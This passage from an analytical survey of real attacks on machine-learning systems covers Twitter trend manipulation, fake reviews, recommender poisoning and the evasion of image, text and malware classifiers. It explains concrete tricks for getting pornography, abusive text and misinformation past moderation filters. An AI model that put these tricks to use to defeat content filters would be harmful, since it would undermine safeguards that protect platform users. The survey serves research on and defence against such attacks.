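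This is poisoning, because the false data distorts an order that every customer sees.

### Fake trends on Twitter

In Turkey, anyone could buy a place on Twitter's list of trending topics. The agencies that sold these places were easy to find on Google and advertised in the trends themselves. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) worked out how the service operated. Astroturfing means faking grassroots support, and they call this version ephemeral because the accounts used to create the trends deleted their tweets within minutes.

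The sellers got some of their accounts through schemes that promised free followers and collected users' passwords. Elmas and colleagues signed up a decoy account for one such scheme, and over the next six months the attackers used it to post and delete 563 tweets. In a sample of 1,031 accounts that took part in attacks, 486 seemed to belong to real people who were still tweeting normally. The researchers reached 13 owners of hijacked accounts, who either hadn't noticed the hijacking or didn't think it was serious enough to deal with.

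When a client ordered a trend, each account posted one tweet at about the same time. The tweet contained the client's phrase and filler, usually a string of random Turkish words. One example translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts then deleted the tweets. Twitter recalculated its list every five minutes and still counted deleted tweets, so the phrase appeared near the top even though the tweets were gone. The client could then post the first message that people saw when they clicked on the trend.

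Elmas and colleagues define the attack formally. Take a set $T$ of tweets that contain the phrase, with posting times $p_i$ and deletion times $d_i$:

$$|T| > \kappa, \qquad \max p_i - \min p_i < \alpha_p, \qquad \max d_i - \min d_i < \alpha_d, \qquad d_i - p_i < \theta$$

In an attack, the accounts post more than $\kappa$ tweets within a window $\alpha_p$, delete them all within a window $\alpha_d$, and leave none up for longer than $\theta$. The filler must also be prewritten or machine-generated. In the attacks the researchers checked by hand, both windows were usually a few minutes long, and most tweets lasted less than ten minutes.

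The researchers could study the attack despite the deletions because the Internet Archive had kept a 1% sample of Twitter, including deletion notices. They labelled several thousand past trends by hand and wrote three rules for recognizing the filler, which contains only letters, brackets and emojis, begins with a lowercase letter, and has two to nine words. A small decision tree then marks a trend as attacked if the sample contains at least four deleted filler tweets (about 400 on all of Twitter) and deleted tweets make up more than 45% of all the filler.

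On held-out trends, the decision tree produced no false positives and detected 98.9% of the attacks. This result is less impressive because the people who labelled the trends were looking for the same pattern as the tree. The test also can't measure how many fake trends the sellers' competitors produced by other methods.

The decision tree found 32,895 attacked trends between June 2015 and September 2019, involving 108,682 accounts. These trends made up only 6.6% of the entries in Turkey's top 50, but the sellers were aiming for the positions that most people see. For eleven weeks in the summer of 2019, the researchers recorded the list every five minutes. On an average day, attacks accounted for 47.5% of the phrases that reached the top five in Turkey and 19.7% of those that reached the top ten worldwide. The researchers found no clear examples in other countries, so the worldwide figure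 consists of Turkish phrases.

The study period began just before a rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election, and four days before the vote the manipulated share of Turkey's top five trends reached 68.4%. The average might have been lower in a summer without an election. However, the 1% sample misses small attacks, so the researchers treat their figures as minimums.

The attacks usually created trends from nothing. In at least 90.6% of cases, tweets that the accounts soon deleted made up half or more of the discussion before the phrase reached the list. Attacked phrases typically reached the list in about five minutes, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. They stayed there for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered the top ten. Real users sometimes continued the discussion. In September 2018, an attack pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians Get Out"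 onto the list and set off a national controversy. Several academic studies later treated the hashtag as a spontaneous expression of public feeling.

### How much the sellers knew

The sellers of fake trends had ordinary Twitter accounts and could see only the finished list, but some of their habits suggest that they had thought about how Twitter compiled it. Attacked trends accounted for 77.6% of location-tagged tweets in the sample, and the tags were false. Accounts with several of them appeared to travel an average of 24,582 km in a week. Elmas and colleagues think the sellers wanted a phrase to look popular across the country. Advertisers' phrases also reappeared with small changes, perhaps because the sellers believed that the list favoured new phrases.

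The timing of the deletions is better evidence of what the sellers knew. In 70.6% of the cases that the researchers could time, the accounts had deleted all their tweets before the phrase reached the trending list. This would have ruined the attack if Twitter had checked whether the tweets still existed, so the sellers must have learned, at least by experience, that Twitter didn't check. The method therefore relied on knowledge of how Twitter's system behaved, but nothing points to an automated search for better tweets, and the same kind of filler still worked after four years.

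The sellers also had little reason to improve their method, since the researchers estimated that 94.8% of attacks with hashtags succeeded, although very small failed attacks would be missing from the sample. Some failures were mistakes, such as typing the hashtag twice. On 1 February 2019, 1,887 of the accounts stopped posting, possibly because Twitter had forced them to log in again or blocked the attackers' addresses. New groups of accounts took over that spring and used the same method.

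Elmas and colleagues reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks, but they were still going on in February 2021. The researchers had suggested a simple fix: lowering a phrase's rank for every deleted tweet. Since Twitter apparently never fixed the flaw, nobody knows whether the sellers would have turned to optimization or found another trick.

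Most of the clients wanted publicity. Of 6,566 phrases that trended through attacks in 2019, 2,131 advertised things like betting sites and illegal football streams, 1,219 were appeals to the government, such as requests for jobs, and 802 were political. One group of accounts pushed 80 phrases for the governing party and 80 for its main rival, so these sellers evidently worked for anyone who paid. Elmas and colleagues cite a BBC report on Saudi Arabia that put the price of a fake trend at about £150. Twitter reportedly charged $200,000 for an official promoted trend in 2013.

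### Bought reviews on Amazon

Fake reviews can influence shoppers directly, and they can also change which products shoppers see, because Amazon and similar sites use product ratings in their search rankings (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021, *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work*). For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and collected a sample of about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. They found about 23 such groups on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 daily review requests per group, although the same people often belonged to several groups.

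A seller posted a photo of the product, and an interested member replied by private message. The reviewer then found the product by searching Amazon for certain keywords rather than following a link from the seller, which Amazon's fraud detection might have noticed. The reviewer paid the full price so that Amazon would label the review a "Verified Purchase". Sellers typically asked the reviewer to wait ten days before posting a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24.

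In interviews for *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), 75% of the reviewers said that targeted Facebook adverts had introduced them to incentivized reviewing, and that clicking on one advert brought more. The recruiters were using one company's targeting system in the ordinary way to poison another company's ranking. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which draws on the same kind of groups, reports that sellers bought only positive reviews, so the recruiters don't seem to have used reviews to attack the sellers' competitors.

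After a seller started recruiting reviewers, the number of reviews per week roughly doubled. The average rating of new reviews rose by about 0.11 stars, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The product's position in search results improved by about a third. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks, but the better search position lasted.

These changes don't prove that the reviews caused the extra sales, because many sellers cut their prices and bought adverts at the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used the fact that Amazon happened to delete far more reviews than usual in mid-March 2020. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around that date, and who therefore got little for their money, with 1,307 products whose sellers had started at other times.

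Their measure was Amazon's sales rank, in which 1 is the best seller and a lower number is better. The unlucky products' rank number rose by about 22%. The logarithm of the other products' rank changed by 0.375 less, which means that their rank number ended up about 31% lower than it would have been without the reviews:

$$e^{-0.375} \approx 0.69$$

He and colleagues describe this gap as a reduction of 45.5%, but 45.5% is how much higher the unlucky products' number was. The estimate is also rough because there were so few of these products, and its standard error gives a range of about 14% to 45%. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, though, because the difference disappeared when the researchers pretended that the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later.

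Amazon eventually removed about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers in this way. Half of the deletions took more than 53 days, while most of the recruiting campaigns lasted less than a month. The deletions don't seem to have reversed the products' gains in search ranking, most of which lasted for at least two months after the campaign. Meanwhile, genuine customers gave more one-star reviews, and the products' average ratings fell below where they had started. The share of one-star reviews rose above 20% for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began. This is evidence against the theory that sellers use fake reviews to get good new products noticed.

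Like the Turkish sellers, these attackers used tricks that drew on knowledge of their target. Waiting ten days and searching by keyword make sense only to someone who has thought about what Amazon checks. But people did all the work manually, and each review cost roughly the price of the product.

### Yelp's suspicious reviews

In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Luca and Zervas studied review fraud on Yelp, which uses an algorithm to filter out suspicious reviews. The algorithm had filtered roughly 16% of restaurant reviews. Luca and Zervas treated these as a stand-in for fake reviews and looked at which restaurants had the most.

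According to WAER (2013), which reported an early version of the study, restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to have fake positive ones. Restaurants with more local competition might also attack their rivals with negative reviews. Chains, which gain little from Yelp, cheated less. Businesses seem to have cheated where they stood to gain, which fits Apruzzese and colleagues' economic argument about attackers' methods.

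The 16% figure probably includes some honest reviews, and it excludes any fakes that got past the filter. A business that had worked out how to satisfy the filter would look honest in this data. Luca told KQED that review sites and scammers were in an "arms race" and that people were finding more sophisticated ways around the algorithms. The study can't show what those ways were, because it leaves out the fake reviews that succeeded.

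### Attacks that researchers calculated

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) showed in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* that an attacker can also calculate where fake signals will have the most effect. They attacked recommenders that suggest items other people viewed along with the current one. They describe the recommender's data as a graph in which each item is a point with a number of views, and a link between two items records how often people visited both. An attacker can raise that number by repeatedly visiting the two items together.

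An attacker can fake only a limited number of visits. Suppose a video site suggests, beside each video, the one other video that shares the most visits with it. An attacker who can fake 500 shared visits wants as many people as possible to see their own video.

| Page | Daily viewers | Shared visits of current suggestion | Fake visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 10,000 | 400 | 401 |
| Video B | 6,000 | 200 | 201 |
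| Video C | 5,000 | 250 | 251 |

Targeting B and C together takes 452 fake visits and reaches 11,000 people, while targeting A, the most popular page, reaches 10,000. With thousands of pages, nobody could find the best combination by eye, so Yang and colleagues formulated the choice of which items to target, and how many fake visits to give each, as a constrained linear optimization problem. They tested the attack on synthetic data and on live services, including YouTube and Amazon, and showed that an attacker could make such recommenders suggest items the attacker had chosen.

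This is closest to a gradient attack on a surrogate, and it takes more knowledge than buying reviews. Sites normally keep shared-visit counts private, so an outsider has to estimate them from public view counts and the suggestions.

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack on the results that a service personalizes for one user. A third party adds false activity to the user's profile, which makes the service give more prominence to content the attacker has chosen. The attack worked on three popular web services, without the user or the provider necessarily noticing. The attacker has to work out which false activity will promote the chosen content, and this differs between services, so the attack seems closer to an informed trick than to optimization.

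*Your Online Interests* (2014) applied the same idea to advertising. A dishonest website can distort its visitors' interest profiles so that advertisers who pay more will show adverts there. The attack influenced up to 74% of the adverts aimed at people who had visited a particular online shop, but only up to 12% of those based on general browsing habits. It could raise a fraudulent site's revenue by up to 33% on average.

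These demonstrations show that live services were vulnerable to more careful attackers, but not that such attackers would have gained much. Optimization helps when fake signals are scarce and the attacker can choose where to put them. The Turkish sellers had thousands of accounts, and nearly all their attacks worked without optimization. An Amazon seller paid much more for each fake review but had to put every one on their own product, which left little to optimize. Optimization would probably have helped most on sites with "also viewed" suggestions, where an attacker has many possible pages to target.

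### Is this only fraud?

Buying engagement could be considered ordinary fraud, unrelated to adversarial machine learning, because people paid for false testimonials long before computers ranked products. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also treats fake reviews as ordinary fraud. In February 2019, it brought a case against a seller of weight-loss supplements that had allegedly bought fake reviews on Amazon, as He and colleagues note.

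The FTC has since adopted the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took full effect on 21 October 2024. Businesses may not write, sell or buy reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. They also may not pay for reviews on condition that they be positive or negative, which covers the refunds in the Facebook groups. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a standard letter to companies it suspects of violations, threatens civil penalties of up to $53,088 each, and Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) gives the same maximum per violation.

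The rule prohibits misleading people who read reviews, whether or not the reviews affect a ranking, so it would apply even to a shop that listed its products alphabetically. Its section on fake followers, views and similar figures covers only those that misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. It probably wouldn't cover a political party that bought a fake trend, however badly this distorted the trending list.

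The Turkish case is the best answer to the objection. The tweets were meaningless, and in most cases the accounts had deleted them before anyone could find them through the trending list. They were posted only so that Twitter's software would count them. The list that Twitter compiled from this false data then deceived the public as well.

Reviews are a more mixed case because they affect both shoppers and search rankings. He et al. found that after a paid review campaign ended, the product kept its new position in the search results but its sales dropped. They attributed the drop to lower ratings and one-star reviews, so shoppers were evidently reading the ratings for themselves. The sellers were also trying to get past Amazon's fraud detection, which is a form of evasion.

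These cases belong in the record of attacks on machine learning, but they should carry limited weight in the dispute over methods. They are good evidence that volume was enough against systems that add up signals from the public. They are much weaker evidence about attacks on malware detectors or face checks, where having many accomplices doesn't help. Counting every fake review as a separate attack would make it seem that attackers almost never optimize, simply because there are so many fake reviews.

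### Learned or hand-written rankings

A narrower version of the objection is that some of these systems may not use machine learning. A simple program could produce a trending list by counting the posts that contain each phrase in the last few minutes, comparing each count with its usual level and sorting the results. Elmas and colleagues call Twitter's algorithm a black box and did not try to reconstruct it, because a 1% sample of tweets was too little to work with. They could tell that it ignored deletions and responded within minutes, but either a fixed formula or a trained model could behave that way.

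Twitter published an estimate of how many tweets mentioned each trend. Attacked trends had more surviving tweets in the sample than other trends did, with a median of 166 against 64, yet Twitter's estimate for them was lower, at 18,000 against 27,000. Twitter may have discounted suspicious accounts in its estimate. If so, it had some way to recognize those accounts but still let the phrases onto the trends list.

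Experiments would reveal only a little about whether Twitter uses a trained model. An outsider could send the same number of posts every week and see whether the result changed, as it might if Twitter kept retraining a model. But the result could also change because engineers adjusted a formula by hand or because other users posted differently. Outsiders can usually know the method only if the company publishes it. Elmas and colleagues could judge that Reddit was probably resistant to their attack because a description of its ranking method was public. That method uses only the votes that exist when the ranking is calculated, so withdrawn votes don't count.

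Rankings are often partly learned and partly written by hand. In a co-visitation recommender, a programmer chooses the formula and users' behaviour supplies all the numbers in it. An attacker only needs to influence those numbers, and fake visits would work in much the same way if a neural network processed them. The distinction matters more when deciding which incidents count as attacks on machine learning. If the target must be a trained model, Twitter's trending list is a doubtful case, and the filters that each fake tweet or review had to pass before it could affect the ranking deserve more weight.

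## Evasion of content moderation and toxicity filters

A content filter evaluates each post separately, so using many fake accounts does little to get a blocked post through. The poster has to change the post enough to pass the filter while keeping it understandable to people. Altered posts are often public, so researchers have been able to collect many real evasions and look for signs of how people made them.

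### Altered pornography on Chinese social networks

China's main social networks ban pornography, but advertisers of sex apps and gambling sites post it to attract customers. For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues collected 4.04 million images in 2018 from two of these networks, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo, and searched them for pictures that advertisers had altered to get past filters.

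Such pictures are hard for researchers to find too, so they relied on the advertiser's need to include a contact address and keep the picture recognizable as pornography. Their program kept only images that contained text or a QR code. It then located the people in each image and ran a classifier on those regions alone, which avoided much of the interference elsewhere. Finally, it submitted the suspicious images to four filters, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one filter missed.

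The program found 4,353 altered images, about one in a thousand. In a test on 500 labelled images, half of which were altered pornography, 91% of the images it flagged were correctly identified. That share would normally be lower where such images are rare. The paper calls the 4,353 images "confirmed", so people presumably checked them.

The alterations were easy to see. Advertisers added visual noise to 48.9% of the images, covered parts of 34.8% with stickers or other objects, rotated 24.9% and blurred 19.0%. A few changed colours, added a texture such as a brick wall, or made the picture semi-transparent. In 816 images, advertisers combined at least three kinds of alteration.

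Noise and blur obscure the edges that an image model uses to recognize shapes, and a change of colour removes skin tones. Yuan and colleagues measured these effects by altering 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and submitting them to the Google and Yahoo filters. A little noise evaded the filters about as well as a lot. Rotating a picture by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference, but rotating it by an oblique angle such as 45 degrees made it much harder to detect, perhaps because the filters' training pictures included few at such angles.

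Of the images from the two networks, 35.6% got past all four filters, and even the best filter, Yahoo's, caught only 39.7%. The detection rates are low partly because the researchers excluded any image that all four filters caught.

It is also unclear how many of the images had evaded a filter on the network where they appeared. Baidu's commercial filter flagged 1,546 of them, but only 958 images in the collection came from Weibo, so at least 588 of the flagged images were on Baidu's own forum. Baidu may not have used that filter on the forum, or may have set it differently there.

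To find out whether anyone had computed the alterations, the researchers looked for images with almost invisible changes that got past all four filters, but found none. To test their search program, they made 200 such images with a gradient attack on Yahoo's model. Yahoo's filter missed all 200, and the program found 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of alterations rather than on gradients.

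This is good evidence, because the advertisers could have used a gradient attack. Yahoo published its model in 2016, so anyone could have used it as a surrogate for the filters on Tieba and Weibo. The evidence against black-box optimization is weaker, since an automated search could also have chosen the amount of visible noise or blur. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of a single picture. Someone probably used software to make so many, but a program that varied the picture at random would leave much the same traces as one that learned from the filter's responses. The advertisers may also have varied the picture to defeat software that recognizes copies.

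Some of the advertisers' other tricks required more knowledge. For example, they used distorted QR codes, and the scanner in the messaging app WeChat could read 595 of these that a popular open-source scanner couldn't. The advertisers had probably tested these codes in WeChat, since an unreadable code would have brought in no customers.

### Copies of the Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. The company's classifiers for violent content missed the stream, but not because of an evasion attack. Facebook said in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) that it had too few examples of such footage to train a detector.

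The evasion began when people uploaded copies of the Christchurch attack video to Facebook. The company had computed a perceptual hash of the original, a short code that is the same or nearly the same for similar-looking images, and blocked uploads that matched. According to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019), it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 or so, about one in five, had already appeared on the site. These figures exclude copies that Facebook failed to find. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that the company later counted 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack.

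Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Rosen blamed a core group of people who kept editing and re-uploading it to defeat detection. He also described a larger group who made matching harder by accident, for example by filming a television with a phone or recording their own screen. News sites re-cut the footage as well. He didn't say how many versions came from each group, so it is unclear how many of the 300,000 copies were attacks.

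The accidental copies show that evading the matching software took little skill. Filming a screen could be enough, so a person who wanted to defeat the software did not need optimization. Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack as well as the picture, and it shared the 800 versions with other companies through an industry database.

### Code words for vaccines

During 2021 the large social networks removed or labelled false claims about Covid-19 vaccines, and many users started to disguise words they thought would attract attention. *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation* (Steinberg, 2021) reports "vachscene" and "wax seen" for "vaccine", and "Seedy Sea" for the CDC, the US public health agency. Some codes were impossible to guess, such as "Dance Party" as the name of a Facebook group and "swimmers" for vaccinated people. Other users covered part of a word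 in an image to confuse text-recognition software.

Users sometimes explained how they were evading moderation, which is much better evidence of their method than the finished posts. Media Matters describes a Facebook group with more than 21,000 members, The Unvaccinated Arms, which had a backup group in case Facebook removed it. A moderator of the backup group reminded members to use code words. In October 2021 an Instagram user wrote "vachscenes" and added, "Let's see if my horrific misspelling of that word prevents that sticker", meaning the link to Covid-19 information that Instagram attached to such posts. The post still had no sticker eight days later. The user made only one attempt but could see the result, which is more feedback than spammers usually get from Facebook's layered defences.

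Spanish speakers used similar methods. Romero-Vicente (2021), a researcher at the EU DisinfoLab, found "vacuna" (vaccine) written with digits as "V4CUN4", with letters that sound alike as "B4CUN4", and with its syllables reordered as "NACUVA". One Facebook post about the supposed dangers of the "V4CUN4" had 84,000 views. Romero-Vicente was looking for significant examples, so her cases don't show how often the disguises worked. They may not always have worked. Facebook attached a vaccine information panel to a post that used "b4.cu.n4s", although something else in the post may have triggered the panel.

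Twitter told Steinberg that it used machine learning to try to catch such codes and that it was adding "c0vid", a spelling her publication had just pointed out. Facebook took the codes as a sign that its enforcement was working. This is partly true, because a code that gets past a filter can also confuse readers. The misinformation researcher Rachel Moran told Steinberg that cryptic codes might limit a false claim's reach but also strengthened the sense of community among people who understood them.

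People kept disguising words to evade moderation despite the drawbacks. Hearing (2022) reported in Fortune that Facebook groups were using a carrot emoji for "vaccine", and that one group with 250,000 members told them to "use code words for everything". When platforms learned to recognize one disguise, people invented another. None of these accounts mentions anyone using software to search for new disguises, and people had little reason to do so while disguises were this easy to invent.

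### Misspelled insults and Google's Perspective

Google and its sister company Jigsaw released Perspective in February 2017. It scores comments from 0 to 100 for "toxicity", meaning rudeness or disrespect severe enough to drive people out of a discussion. Publishers can use the score to decide which comments a human moderator should see.

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested Perspective on its public demonstration page. They took nine of the page's example phrases and altered the insults by hand, adding a dot, doubling or swapping letters, or putting spaces between them. The original phrases had toxicity scores between 79 and 91, and the altered versions scored between 2 and 20.

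*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) later repeated all nine alterations, and *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) repeated two of them in 2022.

| Altered word | Score before alteration, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Altered, 2018 | Altered, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 84 | 20 | 94 | 88 |
| mo.ron | 80 | 13 | 64 | 86 |
| st.upid | 86 | 2 | 38 | not tested |
| S c r e w | 79 | 17 | 78 | not tested |

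In the original experiment, Hosseini and colleagues showed that some changes to a comment could lower its Perspective score, but they did not establish how often a random change would succeed. They kept trying changes until the score fell, and they noted that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings. They could also see the score after each attempt, whereas someone commenting on a newspaper's site might see only whether the comment appeared.

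An attacker could reuse misspellings across comments, because a misspelling that lowered the toxicity score of one phrase usually lowered the scores of others. Someone could therefore compile a dictionary of disguised insults and share it, much as the vaccine groups spread their vocabulary.

The later scores are evidence that Google and Jigsaw had improved Perspective, but they could easily have added the nine phrases to its training data, since the phrases were in a published paper. A better test would be to try new tricks.

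### Why typos, missing spaces and "love" work

Before a program can score a sentence, it has to divide the text into units, a step called tokenization. Suppose a toxicity filter uses whole words as its units and scores them as the invented mail filter did, again blocking anything above 1.0. "Stupid" has a weight of 1.5, "love" has a weight of −0.8, and "they" and "are" have weights of zero. Every word missing from the filter's vocabulary has a weight of 0.1.

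The filter blocks "They are stupid", which scores 1.5. Misspelling the insult as "stpuid" lowers the score to 0.1 because the filter treats it as an unknown word. Removing the spaces ("Theyarestupid") also lowers the score to 0.1 because the whole sentence becomes one unknown word. Adding only the word "love" ("They are stupid love") lowers the score to 0.7, which is enough to get the insult through.

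Removing spaces may fail if the filter treats unknown words as a sign of toxicity. If every unknown word had a weight of 1.2, "Theyarestupid" would be blocked, but "Theyarestupid love" would score 0.4 and pass. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore combined removing spaces with adding "love". One model they studied treated unknown words as a sign of harmless text. It seemed unusually good at recognizing that offensive posts weren't hateful, but only because more than 40% of the words in those posts were outside its vocabulary.

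A filter can instead divide text into short, overlapping runs of characters. In runs of three, "stupid" becomes "stu", "tup", "upi" and "pid". If each has a weight of 0.4, the word scores 1.6. "Stuupid" keeps three of the four pieces and scores 1.2, so it is still blocked, but "st.upid" keeps only two, scores 0.8 and gets through. Removing the spaces from the sentence keeps all four pieces.

Gröndahl and colleagues tested these changes on seven research models. The table gives F1 scores for a word-based neural network and a simpler character-based model. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hate speech that a model catches with the share of the text it flags that is hate speech. "Retrained" means the researchers added altered text to the training data.

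| Change to the text | Word model | Word model, retrained | Character model | Character model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | – | 0.75 | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Digits for letters | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Spaces removed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Common words added | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Retraining did not help the word model classify text without spaces, because each sentence becomes a single new word that will probably never appear again. The character model worked much better on altered spelling, but it too became less effective when ordinary words were added to a hateful post.

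A classifier that weighs the whole text will usually rate an insult as less toxic if a friendly word such as "love" is added after it, even though the insult is still harmful. This weakness is harder to fix than some others. Spam filters had the same problem, and researchers described such "good word attacks" on them in 2005.

The combined trick of removing the spaces and adding "love" also worked on Perspective. It lowered the scores of all nine 2017 phrases to between 15 and 37, and Perspective labelled comments below 40 as unlikely to be toxic. The researchers chose the trick by reasoning about how such models work, without running a search.

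### Spellings from people and from algorithms

Researchers have also written programs that disguise words automatically. TextBugger imitates typing errors, VIPER adds accents to letters, and DeepWordBug, in the version tested here, substitutes characters that look alike. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked whether people write the same disguised spellings that these programs produce.

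Researchers used three programs, TextBugger, VIPER and DeepWordBug, to respell five common offensive words. They then searched for the results in Reddit comments, counting a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. They found 126 of TextBugger's 244 spellings, one of VIPER's 31 and none of DeepWordBug's 31. With a longer list of words and 34 million comments on news sites, they found 7.1% of TextBugger's spellings and less than 0.3% of those from each of the other two programs.

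If many commenters had used VIPER or DeepWordBug, more of those spellings would probably have turned up. But the comments may be older than the programs, and moderators may have removed some. The TextBugger result is weak evidence either way, because people also make typing errors without a program.

People invented more varied spellings themselves. They repeated letters, inserted hyphens and capitalized part of a word to add an insult, as in "democRATs". Most of these spellings sound like the original word, and Le and colleagues used this to collect more of them. Their program gave each word in 18 million sentences a code for its sound, treating "0" as "o" and "@" as "a", and grouped words that had the same code and differed by only a few letters. This produced more than 600,000 spellings.

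The human spellings worked better against defences. The researchers attacked two research models protected by software that removed accents, replaced look-alike characters and corrected spelling. The human spellings succeeded in 73.7% of attempts on average, and TextBugger in 66.3%. VIPER had fooled one of the models almost every time, but its success rate fell below 20% once the researchers stripped the accents. Human judges also found sentences with human spellings easier to understand and more natural than TextBugger's.

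An automated search made the human spellings much more effective. When the researchers disguised a random quarter of the words in 200 toxic comments, Perspective's result fell from 0.95 to 0.90, and when they disguised half, it fell to 0.82. They call this measure precision, but because every test comment was toxic, it must be the share that Perspective caught. The search found the most important words in each comment, tried many spellings of each, and kept the ones that lowered the score most. It reduced Perspective's result to 0.12 when it used TextBugger's spellings as well as the human ones.

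This attack used black-box optimization against a deployed service and worked much better than random changes. That comparison exaggerates the benefit to a real attacker, because a person would disguise the insults and leave words like "the" alone. The search also requires either a score for every attempt or a surrogate model. Developers could get scores from Perspective, but someone posting under a news article often couldn't see them.

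Correcting spelling before filtering is an obvious defence, and it works for some disguises. Ye and colleagues tested four spelling correctors on words that people had altered. Google's did best overall, restoring 75.5% of the words. It handled odd capital letters well but restored only 32.2% of words with special characters. Another corrector restored 80.9% of those but fewer than half of the words with missing letters. Hosseini and colleagues had warned that spelling correction might also increase false alarms.

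### Whether the tricks still work

Perspective will be unavailable for further tests after 31 December 2026, when it will close because of lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its errors have spread well beyond comment sections. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 61 papers that had used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 that had used it to filter their training data. A major update in 2022 did not solve its problems. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) still found "troubling shortcomings" when they tested it on kinds of toxic language that earlier tests had missed.

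Newer image filters remain vulnerable to simple alterations. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google using seven standard changes, such as blur, noise and altered colours. They applied these to 1,000 pornographic images and counted how often a service's verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". Inverting the colours had this effect on 44.0% of the images that Amazon's service had flagged, 8.1% of OpenAI's and 6.3% of Google's. Converting images to greyscale worked less than 5% of the time on all three.

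Scattering black and white dots over the images as noise was more effective, reversing 45.5% of Amazon's classifications even with a limit on how much the picture could change. The researchers used no gradients, surrogate model or knowledge of the services. OpenAI's filter is built on GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model, so moving from specialized classifiers to such models hasn't removed the weakness.

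These rates can't be compared with those from Tieba and Weibo, because the researchers there excluded images that every filter had caught. But they show that noise, the alteration advertisers favoured most in 2018, still gets pornography past a commercial filter eight years later. For text, Alecci and colleagues cite research from 2018 and 2026 in which typos and visual tricks got past deployed moderation systems.

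### Harmless users who disguise their words

People also disguise words because they reasonably fear that a filter will remove something harmless. When Hosseini and colleagues changed "you're an idiot" to "you're not an idiot", the toxicity score fell only from 84 to 73. In tests by Gröndahl and colleagues, adding a swear word to "You are great" raised the score from 3 to 82.

Moderation errors affect some groups more than others. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains why Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender. Most of the training comments with these words were toxic, so the model learned to associate the words with toxicity. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, reports both excessive and insufficient moderation of speech about particular groups.

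People can also use evasion to get around censorship. Political activists in China have replaced banned words with others that sound the same, according to *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022). The advertisers on Tieba used the same technique when they wrote "WeChat" with a letter and an emoji that together sound like its Chinese name. A researcher therefore can't tell from the spelling alone whether the writer was a malicious attacker.

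Romero-Vicente thought that most people who disguised Covid-19 words intended to mislead, but acknowledged that some didn't. She gave no count, and her search for misleading posts would have missed most of the harmless ones. The number of disguised words on a network is therefore a poor estimate of the number of malicious attacks. For example, the Instagram user who tried out "vachscenes" made no checkable claim in that post.

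A platform that blocks every known way of disguising text also silences people who disguised theirs because the filter had treated them unfairly. Broad keyword rules make this worse by giving people whose posts are harmless a reason to misspell words. Twitter, for example, once labelled every tweet that mentioned both 5G and oxygen as Covid-19 misinformation, whatever the tweet said about them.

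## Bypasses of machine learning antivirus and email filters

Adding a friendly word to an insult got it past some toxicity filters, and a similar trick worked on antivirus software. Malware (software written to do harm) is in one way easier to disguise than an insult, because nobody has to read it, and an attacker can often add a lot of harmless material to the file without changing what the program does.

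Traditional antivirus products look for signatures, pieces of code or data that analysts have found in earlier malware, so a vendor has to see a new program before it can write a signature for it. Cylance, an American company that BlackBerry bought for $1.4 billion, relied mainly on a neural network that judged a file by its properties before it ran. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance commissioned a test in which a 2015 version of its software detected malware that did not appear until 2016 and 2018.

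### The Cylance bypass

On 18 July 2019, Skylight Cyber, a small Sydney security company, published a way to make Cylance's product accept almost any malware. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, and technical chief, Shahar Zini, found it. They wrote that they were not AI experts. They chose Cylance because it was a leading vendor and anyone could buy its product.

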